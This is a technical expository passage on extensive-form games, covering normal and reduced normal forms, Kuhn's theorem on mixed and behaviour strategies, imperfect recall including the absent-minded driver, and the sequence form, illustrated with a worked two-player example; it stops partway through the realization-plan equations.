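# Structure theorems for game trees and compact representations of imperfect-information games

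## What is a game tree, and what must a simpler description keep?

In game theory, a game tree, or extensive-form game, models a situation in which players move in turn, chance may intervene, and a player may have to act without knowing everything that has happened so far. Poker, bargaining and auctions are examples of such situations. The tree shows who moves when, what that player knows at the time, and what each player receives at every possible ending.

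A tree is a natural way to write down the rules of a game but is often awkward to calculate with. Game theorists therefore rewrite it as a table of complete plans, a set of linear constraints on probabilities, or a different tree. Most of these rewritings discard something. Harold Kuhn's theorem on randomised strategies concerns what a player loses, if anything, by randomising one move at a time. Theorems by Kohlberg and Mertens, and later by Govindan and Wilson, describe how a game's equilibria vary when its payoffs change. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the game-tree model in 1944. *Trees and Extensive Forms* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2005) reports that Kuhn generalised it in 1953.

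### The parts of a tree

A game tree starts at a single node, the root, and ends at terminal nodes, each of which has one payoff per player. Every other node belongs either to a player, who picks one of the branches leading out of it, or to chance, which picks a branch with probabilities fixed in advance. Payoffs are utilities, and a player values a gamble over endings at its expected payoff. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (Holzman, 2012) also states the assumption that every player knows the whole tree, knows that the others know it, and so on. However, a player may not know which moves the others have made in the current play.

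A small two-player game from Pahl (2023), in *Polytope-Form Games and Index/Degree Theories for Extensive-Form Games*, has almost all of these features. Capital letters stand for player 1's moves and small letters for player 2's. Player 1 opens with L or R. After L, player 2 picks l₁ or r₁ and the game ends. After R, player 2 picks l or r, and then player 1, who does not see that choice, picks L₁ or R₁. There are six endings:

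| Moves | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L, l₁ | 7 | 11 |
| L, r₁ | 0 | 3 |
| R, l, L₁ | 10 | 15 |
| R, l, R₁ | 2 | 1 |
| R, r, L₁ | 1 | 2 |
| R, r, R₁ | 8 | 6 |

After R, both players want to match, either l with L₁ or r with R₁, and both prefer the first match. Player 1 can avoid the matching problem by opening with L, and gets 7 if player 2 answers with l₁.

The tree represents the hidden move using information sets. An information set is a set of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. Player 1's last choice comes at either the node after R and l or the node after R and r, and these two nodes form a single information set. The same moves must be available at both, since otherwise player 1 could use the available moves to tell the nodes apart. Player 1's other information set contains only the root. Player 2 has two information sets of one node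 each, because player 2 always sees whether player 1 chose L or R.

The example has no chance move. If a fair coin replaced player 2 after L, opening with L would be worth 3.5 to player 1 and 7 to player 2, their average payoffs over the two endings. In card games, the chance move is usually the deal.

Both players in the example have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the condition that all nodes in one of a player's information sets follow the same sequence of that player's own information sets and actions. Player 1's two-node information set meets this condition because both nodes follow the root and the move R. The condition would fail if player 2 had no move after L and player 1 chose between L₁ and R₁ there too, in the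 same information set as after R. Player 1 would then be choosing without remembering their own opening move.

### Strategies and the normal form

A pure strategy is a complete plan that names one action at each of a player's information sets. Player 1 has two information sets with two actions each, so player 1 has four pure strategies: LL₁, LR₁, RL₁ and RR₁. The plan LL₁ includes an instruction, L₁, for a situation that its first move, L, rules out. That instruction matters when one asks whether player 1 was right to open with L. Player 2's pure strategies are l₁l, l₁r, r₁l and r₁r, where the first letter is the response to L and the second is the response to R.

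Once both players have fixed a plan, the course of play follows, apart from any chance moves. Listing the payoffs for every combination of plans gives the normal form of the game. In each cell player 1's payoff comes first:

| | l₁l | l₁r | r₁l | r₁r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL₁ | 7, 11 | 7, 11 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| LR₁ | 7, 11 | 7, 11 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| RL₁ | 10, 15 | 1, 2 | 10, 15 | 1, 2 |
| RR₁ | 2, 1 | 8, 6 | 2, 1 | 8, 6 |

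This construction always works in a finite tree. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that it can fail in infinite trees, such as those of games played in continuous time, where some combinations of plans do not lead to exactly one outcome.

The top two rows are identical, because after L player 1 never gets to choose between L₁ and R₁. Merging them gives the reduced normal form:

| | l₁l | l₁r | r₁l | r₁r |
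|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 7, 11 | 7, 11 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| RL₁ | 10, 15 | 1, 2 | 10, 15 | 1, 2 |
| RR₁ | 2, 1 | 8, 6 | 2, 1 | 8, 6 |

Authors use "reduced normal form" in two senses. Some delete only duplicates, such as the second row for L. Others, including Pahl, also delete any pure strategy whose payoffs match those of a random mixture of the remaining ones. Here both definitions give the same three-by-four table. They would give different tables if player 1 had a third opening move that let a fair coin choose between L and R, with L₁ following R, and player 2 could not tell whether the coin or player 1 had chosen. The row for that move would be the average of the rows L and RL₁, starting with 8.5 and 13. It would not duplicate any other row, so only the second definition would delete it.

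Players may also randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws once before play begins. A behaviour strategy assigns an independent probability distribution over actions to each information set. Player 2 might toss a coin beforehand and play l₁l on heads and r₁r on tails, which is a mixed strategy. Or player 2 might see player 1's opening and then toss a coin to choose between the two available replies, which is a behaviour strategy. In this game the two methods give each outcome the same probability, because no play passes through both of player 2's information sets. Kuhn's theorem gives the general condition for this equivalence.

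A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The pair RL₁ and l₁l is an example. Player 1 gets 10 and would get only 7 or 2 from the other rows in that column, while player 2 gets 15, that player's highest payoff in the game. RR₁ and l₁r is another equilibrium, with payoffs of 8 and 6. Not every game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Holzman gives a two-by-two table in which player 2 pays player 1 the amount shown, 8 or 3 in the first row and 1 or 5 in the second, and in every cell one player would gain by switching. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) describes his proof as a simple application of a fixed-point theorem from topology. *Foundations of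 Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) points out that the result carries over to finite game trees through their normal forms.

### How fast the table grows

With two information sets per player, the table is small. But the number of pure strategies is the product of the numbers of actions at all of a player's information sets, so n separate two-way choices give 2ⁿ pure strategies. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* gives the example of a tree in which player 2 moves first, player 1 sees the move, and player 1 then goes left or right. If player 2 has 20 opening moves, the tree has 61 nodes and player 1 has 1,048,576 pure strategies. Deleting duplicate strategies does not help here, because none of player 1's choices rules out any other.

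Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards and one round of betting, shows the effect in a more realistic setting. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) describes its tree, which has six equally likely deals and, for each player, six information sets with two actions at each. Each deal can end in five ways, so the tree has 30 terminal nodes. Each player has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies, so the payoff table has 4,096 cells. Merging duplicates cuts player 1's list to 27, because player 1 has only three distinct ways to play each card: bet, check and then fold to a bet, or check and then call. Player 2 still has 64, because player 2 moves at most once in any play.

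In larger games, reduction slows the growth in the number of strategies but does not solve the problem. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, worked with families of trees in which N nodes give on the order of 2 to the power √N reduced strategies, rather than 2 to the power N. A tree with 400 nodes would still have about a million. Luce and Raiffa, in a 1957 passage that Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger quote, called the reduction of any but the simplest game to normal form "a task defying the patience of man". Computers can handle only somewhat larger games, which is the main practical reason for using the sequence form, a description of strategies that grows only in proportion to the tree.

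The table is also too flexible. In the running example, the tree has six endings and two players, so it has 12 payoff numbers, while the full table has 32. The cells for LL₁ against l₁l and LL₁ against l₁r stand for the same ending, so their payoffs must always match. Changing the table's entries one at a time therefore mostly gives games that this tree cannot produce. Pahl stresses that in general the space of table payoffs can have exponentially more dimensions than the space of payoffs at the tree's endings, which makes it hard to test whether an equilibrium survives small changes.

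### What a rewriting may preserve

A smaller description is of little use if it can't be used to answer the same questions as the original, but some information is certain to be lost. Holzman notes that the tree cannot be reconstructed from its normal form, and the four-by-four table above could equally describe a game in which two people simultaneously pick one of four cards each. Whether such a loss matters depends on what one needs to keep. There are at least four candidates: the probabilities of the endings, the expected payoffs, the set of Nash equilibria, and finer solution concepts that depend on what would happen off the expected path.

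The strictest of the three requirements about actual play is to keep the probabilities of the endings. Two strategies of one player are realization-equivalent if they give every terminal node the same probability whatever the other players do. LL₁ and LR₁ are realization-equivalent, so merging them meets this requirement. Player 2's mixed strategies contain more redundancy of the same kind. An even mixture of l₁l and r₁r plays l₁ half the time after L and l half the time after R, and so does an even mixture of l₁r and r₁l. Player 2's mixed strategies form a tetrahedron with the four pure strategies at its corners, and Pahl uses the example to show that treating equivalent mixtures as a single strategy flattens the tetrahedron into a parallelogram. The reduced table still has all four columns, so it does not show this flattening.

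A rewriting that preserves expected payoffs may still treat different endings as the same. Suppose the ending after L and r₁ also had payoffs 7 and 11. Then l₁ and r₁ would have the same effect on payoffs, and one could merge the corresponding columns, although the two moves lead to different endings. That merger would be valid only for those payoffs, whereas merging LL₁ with LR₁ is valid for every assignment of payoffs to this tree. This difference matters when we study how equilibria change as payoffs vary.

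Doubling all of player 1's payoffs keeps the Nash equilibria, since it doesn't change how player 1 ranks strategies. Deleting an inferior move, however, can remove an equilibrium. After L, player 2 always does better with l₁ than with r₁, but the original game has an equilibrium that depends on r₁. In this equilibrium, player 1 opens with R and then plays L₁ with probability 5/18. Player 2 answers R with l with probability 7/15, and would answer L with r₁. Player 1 expects 5.2 from either L₁ or R₁, and would get 0 by switching to L. Player 2 is indifferent between l and r, and planning to play r₁ doesn't lower player 2's payoff because play never reaches that move. If r₁ is deleted, player 1 can get 7 by switching to L, so the equilibrium no longer exists.

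Many game theorists would want to exclude this equilibrium because it rests on a threat that player 2 would have no reason to carry out. Finer solution concepts are designed to rule out such equilibria. The best known is subgame perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium whose strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is a self-contained part of the tree that starts from a single node and cuts through no information set. The matching problem after R is an example.

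These concepts can be lost even when a rewriting preserves the probability of every ending, and with it the expected payoffs and the Nash equilibria. In the running example, it is a Nash equilibrium for player 1 to open with L and player 2 to answer with l₁ whenever player 2 plans to answer R by playing l with probability between 1/6 and 2/3, because then neither L₁ nor R₁ would earn player 1 more than 7. Only one equilibrium with this outcome is subgame perfect. In it, player 2 plans to play l with probability 7/15, and player 1 plans to play L₁ with probability 5/18 if the subgame is reached. The reduced normal form combines LL₁ and LR₁ into a single row for L, so it omits the 5/18, which is needed to check subgame perfection.

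The same gap appears in computation. Von Stengel and colleagues observe that equilibrium conditions leave the probabilities of moves off the equilibrium path underdetermined. *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, by Miltersen and Sørensen, addresses this problem in an efficient method for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The method avoids the normal form and finds strategies that are optimal from the start of the game. But those strategies may prescribe poor moves at information sets that play reaches only after somebody has made a mistake, which is often when a practical user wants good advice. Miltersen and Sørensen modify the method's linear programs so that the strategies it finds are also sensible at those information sets.

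## When can a player randomise one move at a time?

A player can randomise once, by drawing a complete plan before play (a mixed strategy), or separately at each information set (a behaviour strategy). A behaviour strategy is far shorter to write down. In von Stengel's tree with 20 opening moves, a behaviour strategy for player 1 takes 20 independent numbers, compared with 1,048,575 for a mixed strategy. Kuhn's 1953 theorem gives the conditions under which a player can switch between the two without changing the probability of any ending.

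The theorem covers one player at a time and has two parts:

- If no path through the tree meets the same information set of that player twice, every behaviour strategy has a realization-equivalent mixed strategy.
- If the player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a realization-equivalent behaviour strategy.

Perfect recall also guarantees that no path passes through the same information set twice. If one did, the player would have made more moves before the later node than before the earlier one, but perfect recall requires both nodes to follow the same sequence of the player's own moves. A player with perfect recall can therefore convert mixed strategies to behaviour strategies and back. *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) states the result in this combined form.

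Both proofs start from the fact that the probability of an ending is a product, with one factor for chance and one for each player. Comparing two strategies of one player therefore only requires comparing that player's factor. For a mixed strategy, the factor is the total probability of the pure strategies that make all the player's choices on the path to that ending. For a behaviour strategy, it is the product of the probabilities of those choices.

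### From separate draws to a complete plan

A behaviour strategy can be converted to a mixed strategy by giving each pure strategy a weight equal to the product of the probabilities of its actions. In the running example, if player 1 opens with R with probability 0.6 and plays L₁ with probability 0.75 at the later information set, the weights are 0.3 for LL₁, 0.1 for LR₁, 0.45 for RL₁ and 0.15 for RR₁.

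These weights give every ending the right probability. If a path has the player making the choices a₁, …, aₖ at k different information sets, the weight of every pure strategy that makes those choices contains the probabilities of a₁, …, aₖ as factors. The remaining factors run through every combination of actions at the player's other information sets, and their products sum to 1 because the probabilities at each information set do. The weights therefore add up to the product of the probabilities of a₁, …, aₖ, which is the behaviour strategy's factor. For the endings after L, for example, the weights of LL₁ and LR₁ add up to 0.4, the probability of opening with L.

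The argument requires the k information sets to be different. If a path passed through one of them twice, a player using the behaviour strategy would randomise there twice, whereas a player using a pure strategy would have to repeat the same action, because a pure strategy assigns only one action to each information set.

### From a mixture of plans to separate draws

The other conversion is less obvious, because a mixed strategy can link the player's choices at different information sets. Separate draws have to reproduce the effects of that link. The solution is to use conditional probabilities. For an information set I and an action a, write W(I) for the total weight of the pure strategies that allow play to reach I, and W(I, a) for the total weight of those that also choose a there. The behaviour strategy plays a at I with probability

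W(I, a) / W(I).

A pure strategy "allows" play to reach I if some combination of moves by the other players and chance leads there. If W(I) is zero, the player never reaches I, so any probabilities will work there. Sakos then makes all actions equally likely, while the lecture slides *Games in Extensive Form* set each action's probability to the total weight of all pure strategies that choose it.

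Suppose player 1 in the running example uses the weights 0.1 on LL₁, 0.3 on LR₁, 0.45 on RL₁ and 0.15 on RR₁. The probability of opening with R is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6. Only RL₁ and RR₁ allow play to reach the later information set, so the probability of L₁ there is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. R followed by L₁ then has probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which matches the weight on RL₁. Using the total weight of all strategies that include L₁, which is 0.55, would wrongly give a probability of 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, because that total counts LL₁, which opens with L and never reaches the later information set.

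To prove that the formula works in general, take a path on which the player meets the information sets I₁, …, Iₖ and chooses a₁, …, aₖ. The behaviour strategy's factor is

W(I₁, a₁)/W(I₁) × W(I₂, a₂)/W(I₂) × … × W(Iₖ, aₖ)/W(Iₖ).

The pure strategies that allow play to reach I₂ are exactly those that allow it to reach I₁ and choose a₁ there. So W(I₂) equals W(I₁, a₁), and the two cancel. The same happens at every later step, leaving W(Iₖ, aₖ)/W(I₁). W(I₁) is 1 because the player has made no choices before I₁, so every pure strategy allows play to reach it. W(Iₖ, aₖ) is the total weight of the pure strategies that make all the choices on the path, which is the mixed strategy's factor. If one of the denominators is zero, the player gives probability zero to some earlier choice on the path, and both factors are zero.

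This proof uses perfect recall in one step. The cancellation concerns the particular nodes on the path, but an information set can contain several nodes, and a behaviour strategy must use the same probabilities at all of them. For any node x, one can compute the total weight of the pure strategies that allow play to reach x, and the share of that weight that chooses a. This share must be the same for every node in the information set. Perfect recall ensures that it is, because all nodes in the set follow the same sequence of the player's own choices, so the same pure strategies allow play to reach each of them. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, state this step as a separate lemma before they carry out the cancellation.

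Many mixed strategies lead to the same behaviour strategy. The following three all give player 1 a probability of 0.6 for R and 0.75 for L₁:

| | LL₁ | LR₁ | RL₁ | RR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture converted above | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| The product of the local probabilities | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| A mixture that never uses LR₁ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Any other split of the 0.4 between LL₁ and LR₁ would work, since these two strategies are realization-equivalent. Converting a mixed strategy to a behaviour strategy and back therefore may not return the original weights.

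Together, the two conversions show that every finite game with perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and replacing each player's mixed strategy with an equivalent behaviour strategy leaves all expected payoffs unchanged. No player can then gain by switching to another behaviour strategy, because switching to the equivalent mixed strategy would have brought the same gain in the original equilibrium, where no such gain is possible. Sakos draws the same conclusion and warns that without perfect recall such an equilibrium may not exist and solving the game can become intractable.

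### Two players who forget

*Games in Extensive Form* gives an example in which a behaviour strategy cannot match a mixed one. A player goes left or right, forgets which, and then goes left or right again. Because the player has forgotten, both nodes at the second move belong to one information set. A mixed strategy can assign probability one half to "left, left" and one half to "right, right", so that the two moves always agree. No behaviour strategy can produce these probabilities, because the player would have to go left half the time at the first move, and then at the second both go left for certain, to give "left, left" a probability of one half, and go right for certain, to give "right, right" the same probability.

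The conversion formula fails here at the step where the proof used perfect recall. The only strategy in the mix that reaches the node after left is "left, left", so the formula gives a probability of 1 for going left again. At the node after right, it gives a probability of 0 for going left. The player cannot tell the two nodes apart, so they must use the same probability at both.

A lone decision-maker loses nothing by randomising one move at a time, as long as no path meets an information set twice. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is an average over pure strategies, so some pure strategy does at least as well, and a pure strategy is a special case of a behaviour strategy. A forgetful player who faces an opponent can lose by it. Suppose the opponent guesses "left" or "right" without seeing either move, and the forgetful player earns 1 if both moves go the way the opponent did not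 guess, and 0 otherwise. A mixed strategy that plays left-left or right-right with probability 1/2 each earns an expected 1/2 whatever the guess. A behaviour strategy can guarantee at most 1/4, by tossing a fair coin at each move, because the two moves then differ half the time.

A forgetful player may be unable to carry out the better strategy, because the player would have to remember the plan drawn at the start while forgetting the move made under it. Foo and Schipper call such mixed strategies unplayable for this reason. But if the player can keep a note of the draw, the mixed strategy describes the player's real options better than the behaviour strategy does.

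In the opposite case, a behaviour strategy has no mixed equivalent. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the absent-minded driver in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. The driver meets two intersections that look identical and, at each, cannot remember whether it is the first or the second. In the version in *absent minded driver dilemma*, on the forum LessWrong, leaving at the first intersection is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The two intersections form a single information set, and one path runs through both.

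The driver has two pure strategies: always exit, worth 0, and always continue, worth 1. Neither leads to the best exit, so no mixture of them does either, and no mixed strategy is worth more than 1. Now suppose the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, drawing afresh each time. The chance of leaving at the second intersection is p(1 − p), and the chance of driving past both is p². The expected payoff is

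4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. At that value the driver takes the best exit in two trips out of nine.

The example also raises the question of whether the driver should stick to this plan on arriving at an intersection. According to Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Piccione and Rubinstein found an inconsistency between the decision made when planning and the decision made on the road. One calculation that seems to produce such a conflict runs as follows. Every trip reaches the first intersection and, under the plan, two-thirds of trips reach the second, so a driver who finds themselves at an intersection might give probability 3/5 to its being the first. If the driver now picks a new p for the current intersection and any later one, the expected payoff is

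3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3 rather than 2/3.

Aumann and colleagues reply that the considerations at the two stages differ but involve no paradox. The conflict disappears if the driver can change only the present choice and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, which supports their view. Exiting now is worth 4 at the second intersection and 0 at the first, or 1.6 on average. Continuing is worth 1 at the second and 2 at the first, where it leads to a one-third chance of 4 and a two-thirds chance of 1. That also averages 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. This seems the more natural way to model the choice, since a driver at the second intersection cannot change what happened at the first. But the disagreement is partly about what the model means. Piccione and Rubinstein originally argued that information sets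 and strategies need careful interpretation when memory is imperfect, and in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) they told their critics that they had aimed to point out major problems with the standard model.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, note that the classical definitions of a game tree, by Kuhn and later by Reinhard Selten, allow each play to pass through an information set at most once. This excludes the driver, who can pass through the same one twice. Their own model treats a choice as the set of endings it leaves open, and alternatives at one information set must not overlap. The driver's problem cannot be written down in this model either, because the driver can continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, so "continue" and "exit" would both have to include that ending.

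### Why the equivalence forces perfect recall

Kuhn also proved a converse. If no path meets an information set twice and every decision node offers at least two actions, then a player whose mixed strategies all have equivalent behaviour strategies must have perfect recall. Foo and Schipper note that most textbooks omit the converse, as did Kuhn's later lecture notes.

The proof is easiest with Kuhn's original definition of perfect recall, under which a pure strategy that allows play to reach one node of an information set allows play to reach them all. Kuhn explained this as a guarantee that each player can "remember everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices". Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that his definition agrees with the later ones, including those based on the sequence of a player's own moves, even in games with infinitely many actions.

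Suppose recall fails. Then some information set I contains two nodes, x and y, and some pure strategy t allows play to reach y but not x. Let s be a pure strategy that allows play to reach x. Since I has at least two actions, we can change s to choose b at I and t to choose a different action, c. This does not affect whether either strategy allows play to reach x or y, because the player does not pass through I on the way to either node. Now suppose the player mixes s and t with probability 1/2 each.

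If the other players play towards x, the game reaches x with positive probability, but only when the player has drawn s and so always chooses b. An equivalent behaviour strategy must therefore give c probability zero at I. If the others play towards y, the player sometimes reaches y having drawn t and chooses c, so an equivalent behaviour strategy must give c positive probability at I. No behaviour strategy can meet both requirements, so none is equivalent to the mixture. The mixture plays the same role as "left, left" and "right, right" in the forgotten-move example, and the proof shows that a similar mixture exists whenever recall fails.

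The condition about two actions excludes harmless forgetting. If a player forgets an earlier move but has only one action available afterwards, recall fails, but the player has nothing left to randomise. The converse guarantees only that some mixed strategy has no equivalent behaviour strategy, and that mixed strategy may be useless under the game's payoffs.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger add a test for perfect recall that does not refer to strategies. They represent each of a player's choices by the set of endings it leaves open. The player has perfect recall exactly when, for any two of these sets, either they are disjoint or one contains the other. In the running example, the endings that follow L₁ all lie within those that follow R, and none of them follows L. In the forgotten-move example, going left at the start leaves open "left, left" and "left, right", while going left at the later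 move leaves open "left, left" and "right, left". Both sets include "left, left" but neither contains the other, so the player lacks perfect recall.

### Infinite games and games without a tree

Kuhn's proof adds up the weights of finitely many pure strategies. When a player can choose from a continuum of actions, there may be no sensible way to assign such weights. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger illustrate the problem with a bargaining game in which player 1 proposes a share between 0 and 1, and player 2 sees the proposal and accepts or rejects it. A pure strategy for player 2 is any rule for which proposals to accept. Some sets of numbers are so irregular that they have no consistent length, and therefore no probability. If player 2 accepts exactly the proposals in such a set and player 1 picks a proposal uniformly at random, the probability of agreement is undefined.

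Robert Aumann got around this in 1964 by treating a mixed strategy as a rule that picks a pure strategy according to an outside random draw, rather than as a probability distribution over the space of pure strategies. As Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger report, this let him extend the theorem to games with an infinite horizon and with action sets that resemble the interval from 0 to 1. His result is weaker than Kuhn's in two respects. First, Aumann proved that perfect recall is sufficient but not that it is necessary; Schwarz proved necessity in 1974 under some additional mild assumptions. Second, Aumann's equivalence holds for a given strategy of the opponents, whereas in a finite game one behaviour strategy matches the mixed strategy whatever the opponents do. The weaker version is enough for most applications, since an equilibrium already fixes the opponents' strategies.

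*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2022) does not use a game tree. It builds on a model that Hans Witsenhausen developed in control theory in 1971, which lists the decisions to be made, the actions available for each, and what the decision-maker knows about chance and the other decisions. The model does not state the order of moves, which can follow from who knows what and may vary from one play to another.

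Because there is no tree to follow, Heymann and colleagues must require that every combination of pure strategies and chance events leads to exactly one outcome. This requirement does not guarantee that people could play the game. They describe three people sitting around a table with their eyes closed. Each person extends either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right, and when two hands touch, the third person hears a clap. Every combination of strategies has exactly one consistent outcome, but each person's choice may depend on whether they hear the other two clap, so nobody can go first.

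Perfect recall also needs a new definition in this setting, since "earlier" has no fixed meaning. Heymann and colleagues require that one can order a player's decisions, possibly depending on the play, so that at each decision the player knows everything they knew and did at the previous ones. They prove that perfect recall is sufficient for every mixed strategy to have an equivalent behaviour strategy, and that in finite games it is also necessary. For infinite games they prove necessity under a slightly different condition, for technical reasons. Unlike Aumann, they allow the order of a player's moves to vary but require each player to make only finitely many decisions. Their equivalence, too, takes the other players' strategies as given.

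### Players who are unaware of some moves

In the games so far, every player knows which moves are possible, an assumption that Foo and Schipper drop. They model a game as a collection of trees, in which the largest contains every possible move and smaller ones leave some out. A player at a node of the largest tree may have an information set in a smaller tree, and that smaller tree represents the game as the player currently conceives it. A mixed strategy is harder to interpret here, because players cannot randomise over plans that include moves they have never thought of. Foo and Schipper treat it as a conjecture about how a player will play rather than as something the player chooses.

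With perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy even when players are unaware of some moves, provided that they do not invent a false past. Suppose player 1 can go left, middle or right, but player 2 is unaware of "right". After "middle", player 2 chooses a or b, and after b chooses again, between a′ and b′. After "right", player 2 goes straight to the choice between a′ and b′, believing that player 1 chose "middle" and that player 2 then chose b. Both routes therefore lead player 2 to the same information set. Suppose player 2 plays "a and a′" or "b and b′" with equal probability. After "middle" and b, player 2 always plays b′, so an equivalent behaviour strategy must choose b′ for certain at that information set. But after "right" the mixed strategy plays a′ half the time, so no behaviour strategy is equivalent to it.

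Perfect recall does not exclude this case, because player 2 has not forgotten anything. Foo and Schipper rule it out with a condition they call nondelusion, which requires the situations a player considers possible to include a copy of the true one. The copy may be in a smaller tree, so players can still be unaware of some moves.

The converse fails even with nondelusion. In another example, a player is aware only of L and R, but the rules also allow M and m. After playing either of these, the player would become aware of both but would not know which one they had played, which violates perfect recall. Yet every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, because the player never chooses a move they are unaware of, so play never reaches the point where memory fails. Foo and Schipper recover the converse by requiring each player's awareness to stay constant along every path, which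 they acknowledge is a strong assumption. The example shows that the converse can fail if awareness is allowed to grow. In games where players discover new possibilities, which are the most interesting ones for this theory, equivalence is therefore weaker evidence of perfect recall than it is in Kuhn's setting.

### A description that makes payoffs linear

Even when Kuhn's theorem applies, behaviour strategies have the drawback that a player's expected payoff is not linear in their probabilities, because those probabilities multiply along a path. The payoff is linear in the weights of a mixed strategy. Suppose player 2 in the running example plays l₁l. LL₁ then earns player 1 a payoff of 7 and RR₁ earns 2, so an even mixture earns 4.5. Averaging the local probabilities of the same two strategies gives a behaviour strategy that plays R half the time and L₁ half the time. It earns 6.5, because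 it sometimes plays R followed by L₁, which neither original strategy does.

Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, needed linear payoffs to prove that equilibria exist in certain games with a continuum of actions, so they replaced behaviour strategies with strategic measures. A strategic measure gives the joint probabilities of a player's signals and actions, calculated as if the signals came from a fixed distribution regardless of anyone's actions. A separate factor corrects for how likely each signal really is.

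In one of their examples, Ann chooses L or R, and Bob sees a signal, l or r, that matches her choice with probability c. Let c be 0.8 and let the fixed distribution make both signals equally likely. The correction factor is then 1.6 for a correct signal and 0.4 for a wrong one. If Bob plays L nine times out of ten after seeing l, his strategic measure gives the pair "l, then L" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If Ann always plays L, the true probability that Bob sees l and plays L is 1.6 × 0.45 = 0.72, which matches the direct calculation, 0.8 × 0.9.

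Strategic measures resemble mixed strategies in that each player's expected payoff is linear in that player's strategic measure, and every strategic measure is a mixture of those that pure strategies produce. To use them, Greinecker and colleagues have to assume that signal probabilities vary smoothly with past actions. This excludes games in which one player chooses from a continuum and another sees the choice exactly, such as the bargaining game above.

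Strategic measures also omit part of what a behaviour strategy specifies. Greinecker and colleagues give the example of an investor who first decides whether to learn the state of the market and then whether to invest. A behaviour strategy includes a probability of investing without the information, even for an investor who always chooses to learn the state. Recovering that probability from a strategic measure would require dividing by the chance that this investor stays uninformed, which is zero. Kuhn's conversion from mixed to behaviour strategies involves the same division by zero, and sets the undefined probability arbitrarily.

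## How compactly can a player's strategies be written?

Mixed strategies keep payoffs linear but can be very long, while behaviour strategies are short but make payoffs nonlinear. In finite games with perfect recall, a change of variables gives a short description that keeps payoffs linear.

In the running example, suppose player 2 plays l₁l, while player 1 opens with R with probability p and then plays L₁ with probability q. Player 1 expects

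7(1 − p) + p(10q + 2(1 − q)) = 7 − 5p + 8pq.

The product pq makes it hard to improve a strategy step by step. If p and q are both 0, player 1 opens with L, plans to play R₁, and earns 7. Raising p alone lowers the payoff and raising q alone doesn't change it, but raising both to 1 increases it to 10.

This is an instance of a general problem that Cao and Dang (2025) describe in *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality*. Because the payoff is not a convex function of the behaviour strategy, a player can choose optimally at each information set, given the rest of the plan, and still have a poor plan overall. The pair LR₁ and l₁l meets this local condition because player 2 gets 11, and cannot do better against LR₁, and player 1 cannot gain by changing only one action. But the pair is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 gains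 by changing both actions.

Cao and Dang keep behaviour strategies and strengthen the local test. They add a second set of behaviour strategies and require a player's beliefs about earlier moves not to depend on that player's own choices. In the example, player 1 would then be certain that player 2 answers R with l, even while planning to open with L, and could work out that L₁ is the better follow-up.

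The alternative is to treat the product pq as a single variable, w. The payoff then becomes 7 − 5p + 8w, which is linear in p and w. Since w is the probability that player 1 chooses R and then L₁, it can be any number from 0 to p. The sequence form applies this substitution to a whole tree.

### One variable for each sequence

A sequence is the list of a player's own actions on the path to some node. In the running example, player 1 has five sequences: the empty sequence ∅, L, R, RL₁ and RR₁. RL₁ and RR₁ are also names of pure strategies, but the pure strategy LL₁ is not a sequence because no path contains both L and L₁. Player 2 also has five sequences: ∅, l₁, r₁, l and r. With perfect recall, the last action in a sequence determines the rest, so a player has one sequence for each action, plus the empty one.

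A realization plan gives each sequence a probability. For player 1, write x(RL₁) for the probability that player 1 chooses both R and L₁, and similarly for the others. These numbers must satisfy three conditions:

- The empty sequence has probability 1.
- At each information set, the probabilities of the sequences that continue with one of the available actions add up to the probability of the sequence that leads there.
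- No probability is negative.

Player 1 has two information sets, so the equations are

x(∅) = 1, x(L) + x(R) = x(∅), x(RL₁) + x(RR₁) = x(R).

The last two work like equations for water in pipes: what flows into an information set must flow out through its actions. Player 2's equations have a different pattern, because neither of player 2's information sets follows a move at the other:

y(∅) = 1, y(l₁) + y(r₁) = y(∅), y(l) + y(r) = y(∅).

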